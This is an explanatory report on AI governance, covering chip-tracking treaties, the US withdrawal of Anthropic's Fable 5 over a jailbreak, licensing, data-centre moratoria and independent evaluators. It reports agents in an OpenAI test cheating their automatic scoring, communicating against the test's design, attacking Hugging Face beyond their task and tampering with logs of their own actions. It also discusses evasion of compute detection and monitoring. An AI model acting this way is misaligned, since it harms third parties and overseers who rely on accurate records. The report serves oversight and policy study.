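Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and assembly until a monitored data centre installed it. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher estimated that about three factories made the main processors for AI chips, which would make the factory step fairly simple. If a factory refused inspection, members could stop its production or withhold the equipment it needs.

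China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access there. Taiwan presents a diplomatic problem because China claims the island and most countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a separate agreement that includes the United States.

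#### Finding hidden chips

Finding chips already in circulation is the hardest task. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Further work could probably trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI also keeps a catalogue of large data centres, based on permits, company documents and satellite images. The facilities it has located house only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million. It looked only for very large sites and used public sources. A government could locate a much larger share, since it can demand sales records and send inspectors.

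Satellites are most useful for finding large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

Satellite images may not reveal data centres below about 10 megawatts. The evidence for this figure is thin, since it comes from a test of one researcher's image-recognition program, which detected every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller ones. However, no operator in the test was trying to hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

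Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden AI data centres. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and Bitcoin mines. The US government has identified 137 Bitcoin mining sites in the country, the largest of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would have to visit many innocent businesses, and someone could hide AI chips inside a working Bitcoin mine.

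Villasenor's objection is therefore wrong about the largest data centres but mostly right about small ones. The MIRI draft requires authorities to find clusters as small as 17 H100-equivalents, while satellite detection becomes unreliable below around 10,000. Between those sizes, enforcement would depend on sales records, police work and informants.

### When detection stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold below which a method of enforcement stops working its enforcement breaking point. Algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model that needs an enormous data centre today may later need only a small one. Suppose that building it takes $N_0$ chips now, that authorities can reliably find clusters of $N_1$ chips or more, and that the number required falls by a factor of $r$ each year. Detection stops being reliable after

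$$t = \frac{\ln(N_0/N_1)}{\ln r}$$

years. The MIRI draft uses a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in about 2.1 years.

The threefold rate comes from research published in 2024 and is probably too slow for 2026. METR, the non-profit evaluator, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If algorithms are also improving twice as fast, one year now brings as much progress as two did before, so the number of chips needed falls ninefold a year and the 2.1 years shrink to little more than one. This is a rough estimate, because some of Anthropic's gains may have come from more chips.

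| Yearly fall in chips needed | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Ninefold | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

Satellites that could find sites a tenth of the size would add only about two years at the old rate and one at the new. Slowing the research would gain much more time, as the first row shows, but a single discovery could use up the margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

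The research restrictions are therefore essential to the treaty, but countries would find them the hardest part to verify. Scher himself calls this one of the plan's weak points. His team's best argument is that few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That argument is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research, because a small team with a good model and a modest number of chips can achieve more than it could in 2025.

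More efficient chips also make computing power easier to hide. If new chips do twice as much work for the same electricity, a 10-megawatt site can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 and look the same from above. The draft restricts research on chip design for this reason.

### Smuggled chips and scattered training

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite US export controls. This suggests that governments would struggle to account for existing chips, but it is weaker evidence that they would struggle to track new ones under a treaty. Chinese companies have a strong reason to smuggle now because export controls stop them from buying the best chips legally. Under the treaty they could buy those chips and run existing models if they let inspectors in, so only those who wanted to break the rules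 would still need smugglers.

A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. The draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were connected. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 groups of eight H100s across three continents. That run used about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, above the level at which the treaty would require approval.

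This method can reach the prohibited level. One set of 16 H100s takes two years to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP, so four sets would take six months if they lost no time to slow connections, and eight would take six months if they lost half their time. The chips for eight sets would have cost about 4 million dollars in 2025. The treaty could not reliably stop a determined company from doing this.

But the prohibited level is far below the frontier. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the limit in the most permissive proposals, would take between 4,000 and 8,000 such sites, and someone would probably notice. A low threshold is useful even if some people cheat, because small breaches do not immediately produce the most dangerous models. The gap between the threshold and the compute needed for those models shrinks as algorithms improve.

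### A switch for the world's AI chips

In January 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a simpler control. If a dangerous form of AI seemed imminent, governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years to give people time to prepare. He would first try making developers and users legally liable for harm, and turn to the cut only if liability was not enough.

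Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only with fresh approval every week. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The approval would need signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. All chips would accept the same signatures, so the three bodies could not keep one country's data centres running while turning off another's. Buterin suggested that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain.

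This has an advantage over inspections because nobody would have to examine a company's code or decide whether its chips were training a model or running one. It is also less useful as a weapon than an option Scher and colleagues mention, in which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's chips.

The proposal has two serious problems. Any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which would do more harm as hospitals and power grids came to depend on AI. The switch also works only on chips that contain it, and millions do not. A government that owned newer chips might find a way to bypass it. Chips go out of date within a few years, so the number in use without the switch would fall if manufacturers started adding it soon. Governments could require the switch now without deciding whether they will ever use it.

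### Sovereignty and the use of force

Countries would have to let foreign inspectors into valuable and sometimes secret buildings, as they have done before. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear forces, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. But AI data centres hold trade secrets and private data, and armed forces and intelligence agencies also use large clusters. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which would make the treaty easier to sign but would also make those sites the obvious places to cheat.

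Countries other than the United States and China would have less say. They would follow limits that the two powers could change without them, and they could not buy AI chips from members unless they joined. Some would probably accept this in return for access to chips and protection from a race they couldn't win. India or France might reasonably demand a seat on the council. The draft allows this, but each new member with a veto would slow decisions.

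AI companies would also have much more to lose from treaty limits than earlier industries did. Scher compares AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals that the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out. Annual sales of those chemicals were about 10 billion dollars, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth 4 trillion dollars in 2025. Sales and share value are not directly comparable, but the difference is still very large.

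Military enforcement is the most dangerous part of the plan. Members could attack any country, including one that never joined, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Under the draft, exceeding the training limits without permission creates a presumption of this aim. A breach that took a few dozen chips could therefore give members a legal excuse for an air strike.

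Under the draft, members should normally try sanctions first, use no more force than necessary, and stop once the threat is gone. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could veto any finding against themselves. Many international lawyers would reject the claim that a country may strike first in self-defence against a technology that does not yet exist.

Scher and colleagues point to precedents such as the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in about 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. The threat of attack would therefore deter weak countries far more than the two that matter most. Those two countries' main reason to stay in the treaty would be that if one resumed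 training, the other would too. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, so inspection matters more than the threat of force.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced limits training or allows inspections. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping visited Washington the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and wanted to keep the American lead.

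The visit still led the US to announce a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks included it.

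This is close to the first stages of the path that Scher and colleagues lay out, in which the two countries make joint declarations, set up secure channels and notify each other before large training runs. They negotiate limits and test inspections only later. Advance notice of large runs would be a sensible next step, because neither side would have to stop anything and each could check the other's notices against satellite images of the other's biggest data centres.

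## Government orders that have halted AI products or data centres

No government has enforced a halt on frontier training, but several have halted other parts of the AI business. Italy's privacy regulator interrupted the use of ChatGPT in 2023. The US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two new models in June 2026, and local councils in the United States have paused data centre construction. In each case the authorities could give orders to an identifiable company. None of these orders stopped training, and none depended on a foreign rival stopping too.

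### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, received a report that ChatGPT had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes how the authority then ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data for the time being. The order relied on the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR. Clifford Chance (2023), a law firm, listed its four grounds:

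- OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data (Article 13).
- It had no adequate legal basis for training its models on personal data (Article 6).
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people (Article 5).
- OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but the company did not check anyone's age (Article 8).

OpenAI responded by cutting off users in Italy. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, let users and non-users object to the use of their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on personal data. The Garante (2023) also required OpenAI to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web by 15 May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began.

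Italy's block on ChatGPT gave Europeans some useful rights, including the right to object, using a form, to the use of their data in training. It had much less effect on the models. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had called the training unlawful, but OpenAI did not have to retrain or withdraw any models. OpenAI told the regulator that it could not yet correct false statements about individuals, and offered to delete the information instead.

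### What Italian programmers did without it

Because the block was so sudden, economists could study what happens when a country loses an AI tool overnight. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days before the block with four working days after it. If $Y$ is the share of programmers who produced something on a given day, the basic estimate is

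$$(Y_{\text{Italy, after}} - Y_{\text{Italy, before}}) - (Y_{\text{others, after}} - Y_{\text{others, before}})$$

Subtracting the change in the other three countries removes anything that affected all four, such as the approaching Easter holiday. The full model also allows for differences between individual programmers and for existing trends.

| Programmers | Productive on an average day | Estimated effect of the block |
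|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 points |
| GitHub account opened in 2017 or later | 23.4% | +1.9 points |
| GitHub account opened before 2017 | 22.9% | −0.8 points |

Only the rise among newer accounts is statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard. The evidence is stronger that project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave beginners wrong answers that took time to notice and fix, though it may just have distracted them. Programmers overall became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or task). The age of a GitHub account is also a crude measure of experience.

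The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, first reported a much larger effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which their 2024 paper replaces, studied about 8,000 programmers and found that output fell by around 50 per cent for two working days. Output meant publishing a finished version of a program, which only about 2 per cent of users did on a given day, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an 8.7 per cent fall in productivity in the first week. The estimates differ even in direction, so the result depends heavily on how economists measure output.

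Many Italians also looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. GitHub's AI assistant also remained available. The studies therefore measured an incomplete block on an early product, and they are a poor guide to how much disruption a block would cause now that AI writes so much more code.

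### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a government order to cut off access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all of the product's hundreds of millions of users. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable a message about once a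 minute, and Fable stopped working at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

It could do this because Anthropic had not published the weights, so customers used the models on machines that the company or its cloud partners controlled.

#### The reason for the order

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. When jailbroken, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lawfare cites David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, for the government's side. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

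Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the danger small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim was specific, and the government could have rebutted it by publishing its own tests. The Commerce Department kept even its letter private.

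That secrecy encouraged other explanations. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Others blamed the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

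#### The legal power

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to companies selling chip equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 statute on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

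The legal case for applying either rule to Fable was weak. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule is aimed at countries such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

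Anthropic complied without going to court, but one of its customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued. The government lifted the order after 18 days, which may have made the case moot. The Justice Department made the same argument in litigation over Tornado Cash after the Treasury removed it from the sanctions list. A government can therefore use a legally doubtful power for a few weeks with little risk that a judge will stop it in time.

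#### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again. According to Tech Policy Press, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic said government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were already good, and the order's more lasting result was probably the promise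 of early access.

Users could switch to Anthropic's older models, and Willison's error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8. A rival model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew much of the attention while Fable was unavailable, and two popular coding tools added it on the day of its release. This doesn't show how many Fable customers switched to GLM-5.2, or whether they kept using it after 1 July.

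The order did not ban Anthropic from training models. It came closest to affecting development by cutting off foreign employees, some of whom had built these models. For Mythos, this restriction lasted only two weeks, because the letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the executive order's voluntary review, in which companies give the government 30 days to examine a powerful model before wider release. The executive order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

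On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned open access but limited the launch at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

No known order compelled OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government withdraw a competitor's best product. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). This is the best evidence that the review is mostly not voluntary in practice.

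Critics on both sides of politics reached that conclusion. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called the result an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In August, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress made the same argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By October the government had still not published its framework. Conner pointed out in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

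What happened to GPT-5.6 can fairly be called licensing, although it lacked the published criteria and right of appeal of an ordinary licensing system. It also applied only to release, so OpenAI could start on a successor while it waited. To slow development, a government would need power over an earlier stage, which the proposed training bans would give it.

### Pauses on building data centres

Local governments have acted earlier, before data centres start operating. Coweta County, Georgia, stopped accepting new data-centre applications for 180 days in May 2025. In August, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents fought a large project near drinking-water wells. DeKalb County, in the Atlanta area, began a short pause that summer and later extended it to June 2026.

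Residents mainly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and few of the data centre moratoria were about dangerous AI. The moratoria usually had a fixed end date and gave officials time to write planning rules, such as a minimum distance from homes. They also tended to exempt projects that already had approval. They were well designed as moratoria because a council knows how to write a noise limit and can finish it in six months.

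States have found it harder to halt data centres. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more that would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exception for a project at a former paper mill. New York legislators proposed a three-year pause.

Enforcement is easy at this stage because a large data centre needs planning permission and a grid connection, so a council can stop one by refusing to process an application. It is much harder to know how much construction moves elsewhere. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion in US projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. That total includes forms of opposition other than moratoria, and a delayed project may still go ahead on the same site or another one.

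In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre project that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. The refusal did not stop the project, but it reduced one of the harms residents feared.

Singapore offers the clearest example of data-centre construction moving abroad. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Meanwhile, the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, which had very few data centres, became one of the fastest-growing markets for them in Asia. Johor also had cheaper land and more available power, so it would probably have attracted some of this construction anyway.

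AI training is especially easy to relocate before construction starts, because the chips do not have to be near the users. A county moratorium may therefore delay a developer by some months but is unlikely to reduce the world's computing power by much. A national moratorium would have a larger effect because it would rule out other sites in the country, though companies could still build abroad and keep training in their existing data centres.

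### Secrecy, arbitrary power and lost customers

Most criticism of the June order concerned how the government made it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Gizmodo quoted another critic, Phillips-Robins, who wrote that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

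The best defence of the Commerce Department's order is the need for speed. If a jailbreak really did give attackers a powerful weapon, they could use it while several departments exchanged drafts. This justifies acting first, but not keeping the reasons secret for weeks afterwards. The Garante also acted fast, yet it cited the articles it thought OpenAI had breached, gave the company 20 days to respond, and published conditions for ending the block. The Commerce Department could have done the same without publishing the technical details of the jailbreak.

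Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The government could still act almost as quickly, because a judge could review the order after it took effect.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a security measure from a punishment. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that the government had not acted against models with similar hacking abilities. Starting with Mythos 5 was reasonable, since Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the reported jailbreak affected Fable, and the government never explained why the same evidence would not count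 against other companies. Conner warns that an administration with this power could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in.

A published standard would reduce that risk. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases, because no company can prevent every jailbreak. It is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. These are sensible criteria, but the companies should not also decide what score triggers a withdrawal, because a low threshold would lose them money.

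A more practical worry is that foreign customers may choose AI from other countries. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to them as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." A technology-industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) thought overseas buyers would hesitate if Washington could switch off their systems. The administration was trying to sell them American AI at the time. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the order also cut off allied countries' cyber defenders. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models.

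A withdrawal of less than three weeks could not properly test these predictions. Keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals would justify some lost sales. Foreign customers would probably tolerate occasional restrictions better if they knew in advance what would trigger them and how long they could last.

Foreign competition limits the safety benefit of withdrawing an American model, as well as sales. The Commerce Department could not order a Chinese company to withdraw Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic's tests, could do everything in the Amazon report. Withdrawing an American model protects the public only if that model can do something dangerous that models outside US control cannot. Mythos 5 may have met that condition in June 2026, but the abilities Amazon drew out of Fable apparently did not.

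## Safeguards and outside inspection at AI companies

The Commerce Department withdrew Fable over a jailbreak that officials considered dangerous and Anthropic considered minor, and the public had only the company's own tests to judge by. Such disputes are hard to settle unless someone can measure what a model can do and check how its developer controls it. Developers who reject a pause say they are building the means to do both. They made real progress in 2026, and two of the leading companies have agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. But the available tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and no evaluator can make a company stop when the evidence is poor.

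### How the safeguards fit together

A developer first tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results determine how strong the other safeguards need to be. Governments also run some of these tests. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the US government had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

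The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether two OpenAI models could take over its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models did so without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of 168 dollars for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Real networks would be somewhat harder to take over, because nobody was defending this one and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so the result indicates what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed.

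With models this capable, a lot depends on filters that block harmful requests and answers, like the classifier Anthropic added to Fable. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours of expert work will deter most people but not a well-funded group, and whoever finds a way through can share it.

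Filters mainly protect against malicious users, while monitoring also protects against a model that misbehaves. Monitoring software tracks what AI agents do and often reads their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The software can alert a person or stop the agent. Monitoring matters most inside the company, where staff use models more capable than the public ones and may have fewer filters.

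None of this helps if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the company's filters or monitors. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal them and describes five levels of security. The highest level should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

A safety case ties the rest together. It is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made offshore oil operators write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. For AI, the claims that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will examine at OpenAI give a good idea of what such an argument needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

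- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about it, the company would be able to tell.

Setting the claims out like this makes it easier to find the weak one. For example, a clean record during internal use means little if the model could hide its reasoning.

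A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI company that has already announced a release date would be under similar pressure to assume its system is safe, which is a good reason to have outsiders check its safety case.

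### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. A fault in the test made some of the tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the automatic scoring. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

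The attack did little damage, but it is the best evidence so far of how safeguards can fail together. OpenAI's barriers between the agents failed, and the agents' own judgement did not stop them. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Yet of 533 agents that had already been in contact for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, many because they thought it would help the group.

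The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined. The investigators found only small trials but could not rule out larger changes, which would have been harder to spot. This is a serious problem for monitoring, which depends on accurate records.

More encouragingly, the agents did not seem to try to disguise their chain of thought, so software that read it could have noticed the plan. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Either no monitor raised an alarm about this, or nobody acted on the alarm in time. The investigators could not say which, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

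Two of the three investigators worked for METR, the non-profit evaluator, and the third for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text.

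Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they admit that concern about future access affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They worried that if their account was too uncomfortable for OpenAI, other companies might not invite investigators after the next incident. Air accident investigators don't have this worry, because airlines cannot refuse an investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep logs of such incidents and submit the most serious to independent investigation. That would help, but investigators will still have this worry as long as companies can refuse.

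### What embedded evaluators have done so far

Amodei's first essay on pacing proposed a more permanent arrangement. Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, as ABC News reported, and could watch a model during training and talk to the staff who make it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this level of access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release, when staff may already have used it internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, which tests of the model alone cannot reveal. The Hugging Face attack came from models still in internal testing, so a check just before release would have been too late.

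METR had tried a lighter form of this earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions.

Anthropic went further in the autumn, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-member METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require the team to remove some sensitive material.

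The first results came on 5 November, from work METR had begun in August. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, equal to about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews. The estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before comes from this work, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster.

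METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. An embedded evaluator should be able to say this, and Anthropic deserves credit for allowing it. Readers can't judge who is right without the redacted evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena that evidence.

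OpenAI's programme is newer and more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. The other two are Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory.

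| Evaluator | Company | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | February to March 2026 | Risks from agents used inside the companies |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | Six days, July and August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack |
| METR | Anthropic | August to October 2026 | How much AI speeds up AI research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months, announced November 2026 | Whether models covertly subvert control |
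| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is unfortunate because Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to appear first in internal models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

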